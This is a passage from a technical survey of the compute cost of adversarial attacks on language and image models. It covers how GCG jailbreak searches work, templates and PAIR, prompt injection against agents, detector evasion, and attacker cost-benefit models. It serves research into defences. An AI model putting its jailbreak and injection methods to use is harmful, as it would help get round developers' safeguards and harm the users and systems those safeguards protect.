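Each step of the ImageBind attack computed one gradient and changed every pixel slightly. An attacker cannot change text this way because a language model reads text as tokens, and there are no intermediate values between tokens. Tokens are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 100,000. A gradient attack on text therefore has to try whole substitutions, so each step takes far more compute than a step on an image. Other attacks on the same model need no gradient and take very little compute per step, so the number of steps is a very poor measure of the attacker's effort.

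### Why a gradient can only rank substitutions

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those embeddings. But a PGD step would end at a point that is no token's embedding, so the attacker could not type the result. What the gradient can do is forecast the effect of a swap. If the current token has embedding e_u and a candidate has embedding e_v, the forecast change in the loss is

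(e_v − e_u) · ∇ₑL

The attacker computes one gradient and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are rough, because two embeddings can be far apart and the linearisation error grows with distance. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out a related flaw, which is that the score mixes the direction of the jump with its length. Suppose one candidate is 10 units away at a cosine of 0.3 with the best direction, and another is 2 units away at a cosine of 0.9. For a gradient of length 1, the predicted improvements are 3 and 1.8, so the longer jump ranks higher even though its direction is worse and its prediction is less reliable.

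The best-known attack of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) traces it to HotFlip, a 2018 method that swapped one token at a time. Attackers mostly use GCG for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker adds a string of tokens to the request and looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Each step works as follows:

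1. Compute the gradient and list the most promising replacements at each position in the string.
2. Draw a random batch of candidates from these lists, each with one token changed.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its true loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

An attacker cannot try every string, because 25 free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10¹²⁵ of them, as Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) note in *May I have your Attention?*. They add that text has no natural perturbation budget, since even a long string in a web page or an email may go unnoticed. Against a Llama-3 model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its data, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of 40 examples with 20 free tokens and on 45% with 35.

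The gradient may contribute little to these searches. Pandya and colleagues compared GCG with a version that draws its candidates at random but still computes their true loss. Both ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step on 50 examples. They reached nearly the same loss on average, and which did better on a given example depended largely on the starting string. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) repeated the comparison on AI agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf. In these attacks, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, random candidates succeeded in about 33% of attempts and gradient-guided ones in about 25%. Both experiments used hidden instructions and small models, so the gradient may help more with other attacks or larger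 models.

If this result holds generally, it counts against any defence that only spoils the gradient. In the GCG set-up described below, the gradient accounts for about 2% of the computation in a step, and the trial runs account for nearly all the rest. An attacker who gives up the gradient loses little and saves a little computation. The attacker can also work around a spoiled gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the model's own gradient with a learned prediction and leaves the trial runs unchanged, and a GCG variant described in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) uses a margin-type loss to avoid gradients that vanish in the softmax. To stop GCG, a penalty would have to flatten the true loss across whole token substitutions, which are much larger than the infinitesimal changes on which a gradient penalty acts.

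### Penalties on embedding gradients

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a penalty on the norm of its embedding gradients and then attacked it with GCG. The penalty is easy to apply to text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used Ross and Doshi-Velez's version on text classifiers, mainly to improve explanations of their decisions. Maloyan (2026) writes in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that robustness methods for images do not carry over directly because tokens are discrete and text is generated word by word.

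In the closest experiment, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, trained the gradient to identify the model's input tokens instead of making it small. They used double backpropagation to train a tiny model, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, to predict the next token and also produce embedding gradients from which its input tokens could be identified. GCG searched for nonsense prompts that lead to a given continuation. It succeeded 95.9% of the time against the ordinary model and 82.8% to 89.3% of the time against five of the six modified ones. The search took an average of 277 steps for the ordinary model and 274 to 320 for those five, with a standard deviation of about 140, so it hardly got longer.

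Against the sixth modified model, GCG succeeded only 0.8% of the time. Gabrielli and colleagues retrained the model, got the same result, and say that it needs deeper investigation. Gradient masking is an obvious possible explanation, since they tried no attack that works without gradients. Running GCG with random candidates would test this with little compute.

Another line of work uses small perturbations again, this time applied directly to the embeddings during training. For each harmful request, PGD searches for a small shift of every token's embedding that makes a harmful answer likely, and the developer trains the model to prefer a safe answer given the shifted embeddings. These embeddings don't correspond to real text, but finding them takes much less computation than running GCG inside the training loop. As with images, training against small enough shifts approximates a gradient-norm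 penalty, in this case on the gradients with respect to the embeddings of harmful requests.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026), Fu and Wang added a regulariser to this training. It penalises the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. For a simplified linear transformer that solves regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack. The bound is lower when the training perturbations are larger and when the singular values are neither too large nor too small. Singular values have an intuitive link to token swaps, because no two embeddings can be farther apart than √2 times the largest singular value. On six real language models and six jailbreak attacks, the regulariser gave a better balance of robustness and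 usefulness than the same training without it. Because it acts on the embedding matrix and not on gradients, this result doesn't show whether a gradient penalty would help.

Defenders have also used gradient norms to detect attacks. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) flags a request when small changes to it sharply change a measure of the model's tendency to refuse. A version of GCG adapted to this detector lowered the gradient norm, but not below the detection threshold. However, *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) reports a combined attack that evaded the detector.

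### Large gradients with no consistent direction

A July 2026 experiment suggests that the size of the gradient may matter little. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran compared two ordinary language models with two diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over many rounds. They ran a GCG-type search for 50 steps on 50 trivia questions to find a suffix of four or eight tokens that would make the correct answers less likely.

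| Model | Type | Accuracy without attack | Largest drop in accuracy | Gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.185 | −0.02 (a rise) | 2,100 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.545 | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.220 | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.400 | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The attack was most effective against the model with by far the smallest gradient. Gradient norms are not strictly comparable between models, because rescaling the embeddings, like rescaling logits, can change the gradient without changing any answers. Still, the diffusion models' resistance to the attack clearly did not come from small gradients.

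Yadav and colleagues attribute the attack's difficulty to the direction of its gradients. A diffusion model's training loss is an average over many random masks, but their attack estimated each gradient from a single random mask. Successive gradients pointed in different directions, and the loss went up and down instead of rising steadily as it did for the ordinary models. This counts as gradient masking under the definition in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The attack did not use the usual remedy of averaging each gradient over many random draws.

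LLaDA's low initial accuracy is another reason for caution. Yadav and colleagues looked for a drop of at least 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, LLaDA could hardly have shown one, because it started at only 18.5%. Yadav and colleagues claim resistance only to short searches of this kind, and they cite a jailbreak designed for diffusion models that succeeds almost every time.

### Counting floating-point operations

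To compare attacks as different as these, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations that a computer performs. One pass of a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL of them. Unlike running time, this number does not depend on the hardware. They count the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge, which is another language model that decides after each step whether the answer is harmful. They tested three attacks:

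- JailBroken puts the request into a ready-made template, chosen at random from eight. A step costs one answer from the target and one call to the judge.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, which adds one pass through that model.
- GCG tries 128 candidates per step. With the gradient counted as three more passes, a step costs 131 × 2NL, plus the answer and the judge.

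A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests an attack has broken against the average compute used per request. Suppose each step takes 50 TFLOPs (a TFLOP is a trillion operations) and the first step breaks 30 of 100 requests. The attacker continues with the other 70, so the average after two steps is 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85 TFLOPs. If 55 requests have been broken by then, the curve passes through 85 TFLOPs and 55%. The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute used when the attack first succeeds on at least half of the requests, or 85 TFLOPs here. The compute per success is 85/0.55, or about 155 TFLOPs.

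The study covers ten models and two sets of harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request and ten repetitions. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs on HarmBench, a set of 200 requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu3-8B, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu3-8B, fine-tuned on example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
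| Tulu3-8B, then trained on preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu3-8B, then trained by reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
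| Qwen3-8B, attacked by transfer | not reached (15%) | not tested | not tested |

Later training did not always make a model harder to attack. The four Tulu3 rows are successive stages of one training process, and the second stage resisted best. By the last stage, the compute needed for the template attack had halved, from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Compared with Qwen3-4B, it took 16% more compute to attack with templates and 43% more with PAIR. But GCG, which had not reached 50% risk on Qwen3-4B within ten steps, reached it on SafeRL at 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks written in natural language, which GCG's strings do not resemble. With templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on SafeRL varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment.

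JailbreakBench, the other set of requests, gave much the same picture, although some of its requests come from HarmBench.

### Where the twentyfold increase comes from

The compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20 times for GCG between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only 2.8 times for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models strongly deter gradient attacks and hardly deter attacks that need little compute. However, much of the difference comes from how the compute is added up.

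Nearly all the compute in a GCG step is proportional to the number of parameters. With a 100-token prompt, the 131 passes in a step take about 13 TFLOPs on the small model and 183 on the large one, a factor of 14. The extra steps that the larger model required account for only a further factor of about 1.4.

The template figure rises slowly because it includes the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. An answer of 320 tokens from the 0.5B model takes about 0.3 TFLOPs, so even ten answers would explain only 3.2 of the 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge must account for the rest. Without it, the computation for each template attempt would also be 14 times larger on the 7B model. An attacker who reads the answers has no need of a judge. (The paper's average of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per judge input cannot be right, since one such call would take at least 29 TFLOPs, more than several of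 the totals. The lengths may be in characters.)

The success rates are better evidence that model size helps against GCG in particular, since they fell from 99% to 73% for GCG but only from 99% to 94% for templates. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that GCG succeeds less often against larger models.

### Ten steps and one judge

The ten-step limit favours the defender in the GCG column. Each step changes one token, so ten steps can replace at most half of the 20-token starting string. Pandya and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and Hofer and colleagues for 800. "Not reached" therefore means only that a very short search failed. But 500 steps on the 7B model would take about 92,000 TFLOPs, roughly 4,000 times the compute templates need to reach 50% risk.

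The judge is a weak point, especially for PAIR, because it is given the rewritten request and not the original. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR started from a question about downloading pirated files without getting caught and ended with one about sharing open-source software. The target gave a harmless answer, which the judge counted as a success. Hofer and colleagues could check their judge, GPT-5-mini, against what the agents did. On Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the successes the judge predicted were real.

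The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the attacks adapts to a particular defence. The FLOP count also excludes the human work of writing the templates, though later attackers can reuse published templates without repeating that work.

The paper is also inconsistent about which surrogate model GCG used to build its strings for the transfer attack on Qwen3-8B. The surrogate is given as Tulu3-8B, the version trained on preferences, in the description of the models, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results section, the caption of the main table and the appendix. Qwen2.5-0.5B is much more likely, because the reported efficiency of 0.0049 units of risk per TFLOP, at a success rate of 15%, implies roughly 30 TFLOPs in total, while a single GCG step on an 8B model takes about 210 TFLOPs.

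On JailbreakBench, only 6% of the transferred attacks worked. On both benchmarks, success rose over the first steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the surrogate would probably not have helped. The surrogate and target also come from the same developer, which may have made transfer easier. Hofer and colleagues built strings on Qwen3-4B and selected ones that worked on that model. These strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but still less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

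### The cheapest working attack

An attacker who can choose will use the working attack that needs the least compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, reaching 50% risk takes 399.7 TFLOPs with GCG, 38.9 with PAIR and 22.8 with the templates. A perfect defence against GCG would leave the minimum at 22.8 TFLOPs, and stopping the templates as well would raise it to 38.9. GCG's figure would matter only for a model that already withstood both of the other attacks.

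On Qwen3-4B, the gradient-based attack GCG did not succeed on half of the requests within ten steps, but templates did, using 21.2 TFLOPs. A gradient-norm penalty has no obvious effect on a template attack, because a template rewrites the whole prompt and does not search along a gradient.

Hofer and colleagues' tests with agents also favoured prompt rewriting over GCG. They used TAP, a stronger relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once, with GPT-5 writing the attacks. TAP succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG, and took 0.6 hours per run instead of 1.5. These hours understate the compute TAP used because they don't account for the size of the machines that ran GPT-5. But TAP doesn't need access to the target's parameters, and it succeeded in 4.5% of attempts on GPT-5, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings.

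The minimum compute an attack needs can differ between requests. Templates failed on 6% of the requests to Qwen2.5-7B and on half of those to the fine-tuned Tulu3 model. An attacker who wants an answer to one of those requests needs a stronger search, and a defence against GCG could increase the compute required. Ehghaghi and colleagues report each attack separately and don't identify the requests that only GCG could break, so how often the defence would have this effect is unknown. Even GCG needed little compute at this scale. A run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request.

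## When a higher cost stops an attacker

Whether a higher cost stops an attacker depends on how much a successful attack is worth and how many attacks the cost is spread across. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, the three minutes that GCG took per request cost ten cents. A defence that made the attack 100 times as expensive would raise this to $10. That would deter someone who was merely curious about a forbidden answer, but not someone who expected to earn $1,000 from it.

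### The attacker's decision

An attacker who weighs only costs and gains should go ahead if

pV > c + F/n

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, V is the value of a success, and c is the cost of one attempt, such as computation and query fees. F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, which might include training a substitute model or working out how a defence behaves, and n is the number of attempts that use this preparation.

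Suppose preparation costs $1,500, each attempt costs $1 and works half the time, and a success is worth $100. Each attempt then gains $49 on average, before preparation costs. An attacker who makes one attempt can expect to lose $1,451, while one who makes 1,000 attempts can expect to gain $47,500, because the preparation cost is spread out to $1.50 per attempt. The attack becomes profitable at 31 attempts. The defender would have to raise the preparation cost above $49,000 to deter the second attacker that way alone, but raising the cost of each attempt above $50 would deter both.

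Evading stateful detection costs an estimated $1,500 or so per adversarial example. If every use needs a new example, this cost is part of c and deters anyone who gains less than that from a success. If one altered image can pass the same filter a thousand times, it is a fixed cost that averages $1.50 per use.

### A game between attacker and defender

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model the decision as a game in which both sides choose at the same time. The defender picks either an ordinary classifier, which is more accurate on clean inputs, or a robust one, which is more accurate under attack. The attacker controls a fraction r of the inputs and decides whether to attack them. Each attempt costs c, a success earns V and a failure brings a penalty P, for instance because it helps the defender to identify the attacker. Attacking pays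 if the success rate is higher than

(c + P)/(V + P)

Preparation costs drop out because the model assumes that the attacker has already paid them. Without a penalty, the condition is the decision rule above with F set to zero. For a success worth $100, it gives these thresholds:

| Cost per attempt | Penalty for a failure | Attacking pays above a success rate of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $0 | 1% |
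| $20 | $0 | 20% |
| $1 | $50 | 34% |
| $20 | $50 | 47% |
| $1 | $115 | 54% |

Samsinger and colleagues argue that real attackers face conditions close to those in the first row. Few people are punished for such attacks, and the reward is usually far larger than the cost of computing a perturbation. The threshold is then almost zero, so even a slight chance of success makes attacking rational. Both conditions must hold, because with a $50 penalty the threshold is 33% even when attempts are free.

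The last row shows roughly what it would take to protect Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 54% of images under attack. A penalty for failure has no effect on an attack that never fails, so it deters more when the model is also robust. In the game, the attacker's cost per attempt does not depend on the defence. This is an acknowledged simplification that leaves out defences that lengthen the search, but their effect is easy to add. A defence that raises the cost from $1 to $20 moves the attacker from the first row to the second, but this still would not protect a model that fails half the time.

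For the defender, the robust classifier is worth using only if

r > Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accuracy it loses on clean inputs and Δrob is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the threshold is about 17%, and for a later set of CIFAR-10 defences it is about 10%. Samsinger and colleagues think that attackers may control as little as 1% of inputs in practice, in which case the ordinary classifier would be the better choice.

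The same calculation can be used to compare a gradient-norm penalty with adversarial training. For Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin transformers under attack at 4/255, both methods beat ordinary training once attackers control about 11% of inputs. The penalty is best only between 11.1% and 11.3%, and above that adversarial training is best. At 2/255, the penalty is best from 8.8% to 33%. On accuracy alone, the penalty therefore makes sense mainly against small perturbations. Training costs are treated as equal for all classifiers in the game, so the comparison doesn't account for the penalty's shorter training time.

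It also assumes that an error on an attacked input does no more harm than an error on a clean one. If it does w times as much harm, Δrob in the formula becomes wΔrob. With w = 100, the threshold for Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 17% to 0.2%. The advice to leave a classifier undefended therefore suits a photo-sorting service much better than a security filter.

### The work factor in cryptography

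Cryptographers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who can only guess has to try half of them on average. At a trillion guesses per second, this takes about five billion billion years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds little to the user's. The AES cipher needs only 40% more rounds of computation with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one. As long as nobody finds a method much faster than guessing, c is greater than any possible V.

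No defence covered so far has shown this property. The table gives the effect of doubling what the defender controls:

| What the defender doubles | Attacker's cost rises by a factor of | Price to the defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key length, from 128 to 256 bits | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 40% more computation |
| Random noise on a model's scores | at most 4 | less accurate scores |
| Query history in stateful detection | at most 2 | twice the storage |
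| Adversarial-training compute | less than 2 | twice the compute |

The last row comes from experiments on language models, described below. The two rows above it are upper limits, because attackers can take larger steps to overcome noise or open new accounts to escape the history.

A 128-bit key is harder to find than a jailbreak, even though the 10¹²⁵ possible strings of 25 tokens far outnumber the possible keys. Only one key is right, and a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other wrong guess. Many strings can jailbreak a model, and an attacker can usually tell from the loss or the scores whether the latest change has helped. To get a work factor like a cipher's, a defence would have to remove every such signal, and gradient masking removes only one of them.

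### Who pays more as both sides spend

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the compute needed to attack a model grows with the compute used to defend it. They turned language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. The largest Pythia model had almost 12 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen2.5 model had 14 billion. In each round of adversarial training, they ran GCG against the current model to produce 200 new attacked examples, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked. They worked out how much compute GCG needed to succeed on 2% of examples after different amounts of this training.

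At every model size compared, doubling the training compute less than doubled the attacker's cost. On a graph of attacker cost against training compute with logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, using 100 times as much training compute would make each attack only ten times as costly.

However, the defender runs adversarial training once, while the attacker must spend compute on every example. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training cut this to under 10% using a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, ten times as much as one attack. A slope below 1 means that each further gain in protection takes more compute than the last, but a defender who faces thousands of attacks can still use less compute in total than the attackers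 do.

This advantage depends on attackers using the kind of attack the model trained on. The training examples had GCG's tokens at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues put the tokens at the beginning instead, the training gave no reliable protection at any model size. Large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through the prompt, while small models gained it more slowly or stopped improving.

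Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute. Attack compute also rose relative to defence compute as models grew. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, because the attacker had the advantage at every size compared. The experiments also covered mainly classifiers, and GCG uses a lot of compute to produce training examples, so a more efficient method might improve the defender's position.

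*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) used the same public data to study how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes. The measure included all the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until GCG's success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Accuracy on clean inputs had to stay within two points of its starting value.

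For eight Pythia models on the spam task, defence compute grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Doubling a model's size raised defence compute by about 52%. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed about 33 times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of these was so uncertain that growth could have been nearly proportional to size.

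Canale did not measure how many more iterations of GCG would bring the success rate back above 10%. Every test used 128 iterations, and the compute for each iteration is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The attacker's compute therefore grew faster with model size than the defender's, which looks encouraging, but Howe and colleagues found that success kept rising as attackers used more compute.

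The exponent may also be too low. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for small models. These differences probably inflated the cost for small models and made it seem to grow more slowly with model size. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared one training procedure, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

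The figure also applies to only one method of defence. Models trained on random strings instead of GCG's never reached the target, and GCG still succeeded against them at least 15% of the time. The largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, and none of the models was an assistant that could be jailbroken.

### Compute spent on each answer

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model work longer on the intermediate steps it writes before replying. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks.

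In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Longer passages made the attack more effective, but for a passage of any fixed length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page.

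Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were open to interpretation. Given a harmful request, an attacking language model could usually find an innocent-sounding version within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which counted some answers as harmful that may not have broken the target's own rules. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The defender can watch for suspiciously short reasoning.

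A test with forty people measured attacker effort more directly. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break a content rule at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore about doubled the human effort per success, a much smaller increase than a longer encryption key provides.

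Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the idea again on 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. When QwQ-32B's limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the model went from ignoring about 35% of hidden instructions to ignoring about 75%. An attacker who moves from one target to the next would then need four attempts per success instead of about 1.5. The defender used 160 times as many reasoning tokens to make the attacker need 2.6 times as many attempts. The defender also pays for these tokens on every honest query, although the extra reasoning may be worth paying for anyway because it improves answers.

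Longer reasoning can even help an attacker who can read it. Wu and colleagues point out that every additional token is another chance for the model to write something harmful. If the chance were 0.01% per token, the chance of any harmful output would be 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In their tests with hidden instructions, the share of one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning texts that were free of harmful content fell from about 90% to under 20% as reasoning grew longer. The harm depends on the attacker's aim, since a secret password is lost as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a hidden instruction may do no harm unless the model acts on it.

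The evidence is weaker for attacks on images. In October 2025, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra compute helps only when the model is already robust enough to follow instructions on attacked inputs. They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. PGD altered each image to make the model give a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the prompt told the model to trust a sentence that described the object correctly, and repeated that sentence up to five times. With a budget of 64/255, PGD needed this many steps on average:

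| Adversarial training | No defence | Sentence given once | Sentence given five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The defence clearly helped the most robust model most. But two-thirds of that model's gain came from giving the sentence once, which adds useful information as well as compute. Repeating it added only 12 steps, and the two averages have standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4. The table is therefore better evidence for combining adversarial training with a good instruction than for using more compute. Even 63 steps is a very short search. A budget of 64/255 also lets the attacker change the picture visibly, and some successful attacks on the robust model made a ball look like a cube.

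At a perturbation size of 16/255, PGD did not succeed against the heavily trained model within 100 steps, even without the defence. For the lightly trained model, the defence raised the average number of steps from 18.8 to 27.2, so a model with little adversarial training can also benefit when the perturbation is small.

McDonald and colleagues also let the models reason step by step about 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool chatbots. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for models without adversarial training, 9.5 for those with light training and 11 for those with heavy training. They count only the last two gains as statistically significant. The order fits their hypothesis, but the difference between the smallest and largest gains is nine images.

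### Attacks get cheaper

A published test measures the cost of an attack using the methods available at the time. Three recent papers show how that cost can fall while the model stays the same.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (May 2026) describes a way to attack a model without running the backward pass. The attacker runs only part of the forward pass, then multiplies the model's internal signals by a matrix fitted in advance to predict the gradient's direction. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the attack used FGSM to perturb the embeddings of harmful requests. Predicting the gradients raised the attack's speed from 5.1 to 60.5 requests per second. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11.

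Predicted gradients suit an attacker who will accept a success on any request. An attacker with one particular request still does better with the true gradient, because five steps of PGD using the true gradient succeeded 32.4% of the time, while no version using predicted gradients exceeded 8.1%. For GCG, which produces text instead of perturbed embeddings, predicted gradients roughly doubled the number of successes per second wherever the attack worked at all.

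The attacker can fit the matrix once and reuse it for every request. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the faster attack saved that much time after 1,280 to 2,113 requests. The faster attack also fails more often, so it is fairer to count successes. At the speeds and success rates in the main experiment, the attack makes up for the fitting time after roughly 70 to 115 successes. A new version of the model may force the attacker to fit the matrix again, so frequent updates increase the average time per attack, but each refit takes only a few minutes of computing.

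A second way to reduce an attack's computation is to stop it sooner. Evaluators often run PGD for 1,000 iterations per image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noticed that a search with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited. It can then only repeat the same loop, so they stop the search there. Across 12 defended models, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% fewer iterations, although it saved less than 2% of iterations on two CIFAR-100 models.

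Almost all of this saving is on images that PGD cannot break. On the images it breaks, it typically needs only two or three iterations, so an attacker who does not care which image works can save even more by giving up early. For one of the ImageNet models, the full 1,000-iteration search takes about 3,000 iterations per success, and stopping at loops reduces this to about 280. Successful attacks on this model take 3.6 iterations on average, so at least 64% of them must finish within nine. Giving up on every image after nine iterations would therefore reduce the search to fewer than 60 iterations per success.

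The targeted version of APGD, which AutoAttack runs against nine wrong classes in turn, also has a faster alternative. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity) replaces these runs with a single one. It starts with cross-entropy, takes a few steps away from an unlikely class, and then switches to the DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, the new attack lowered accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the targeted version reached 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. The new attack therefore left accuracy 0.15 percentage points higher but took 86% less time. On another network, where both attacks used restarts, it took 43% less time.

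Attacks that need less computation help honest evaluators as much as attackers. If a defence has moved the nearest adversarial example outside the perturbation budget, a faster search within the budget still finds nothing. But if the defence has only made the search longer, each faster attack removes part of the protection, and the defender cannot restore it as a cryptographer would, by adding a few bits to a key.

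### Many small attackers, or one success

Raising costs works best against large numbers of people who each have little to gain, such as spammers or users who try to get past a filter for fun. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, and a success is worth $10 to 900 of them, $100 to 90, and $10,000 to ten. A defence that raises the average cost of a success from $1 to $20 deters the first 900. If every attack does the same harm, this prevents 90% of the harm. The defender can then tolerate the remaining attacks or pay people to review them.

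If harm grows with what the attacker stands to gain, the same defence prevents much less of it, because a cost of $20 will hardly deter an attacker who expects $10,000 from a success. The 900 attackers who give up account for less than 8% of the total value at stake, while the ten most motivated account for 85%.

Relying on cost is hardest to justify when a single success does most of the damage, as when a model reveals a secret key or dangerous instructions. At the highest reasoning level in Zaremba and colleagues' test, about one attempt in 23 succeeded. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Publishing a jailbreak template makes this worse because, until the developer blocks it, others can use it without paying to find their own.

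A longer search can still help the defender if they are watching for attacks. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing the attacker. The chance of discovery is about 10% over 11 attempts and about 21% over 23. Once the defender discovers the attacker, they can close the account or fix the weakness before the attacker exploits it. This does not work against an attacker who searches on a copy of the model or a good substitute and sends only the input that works.
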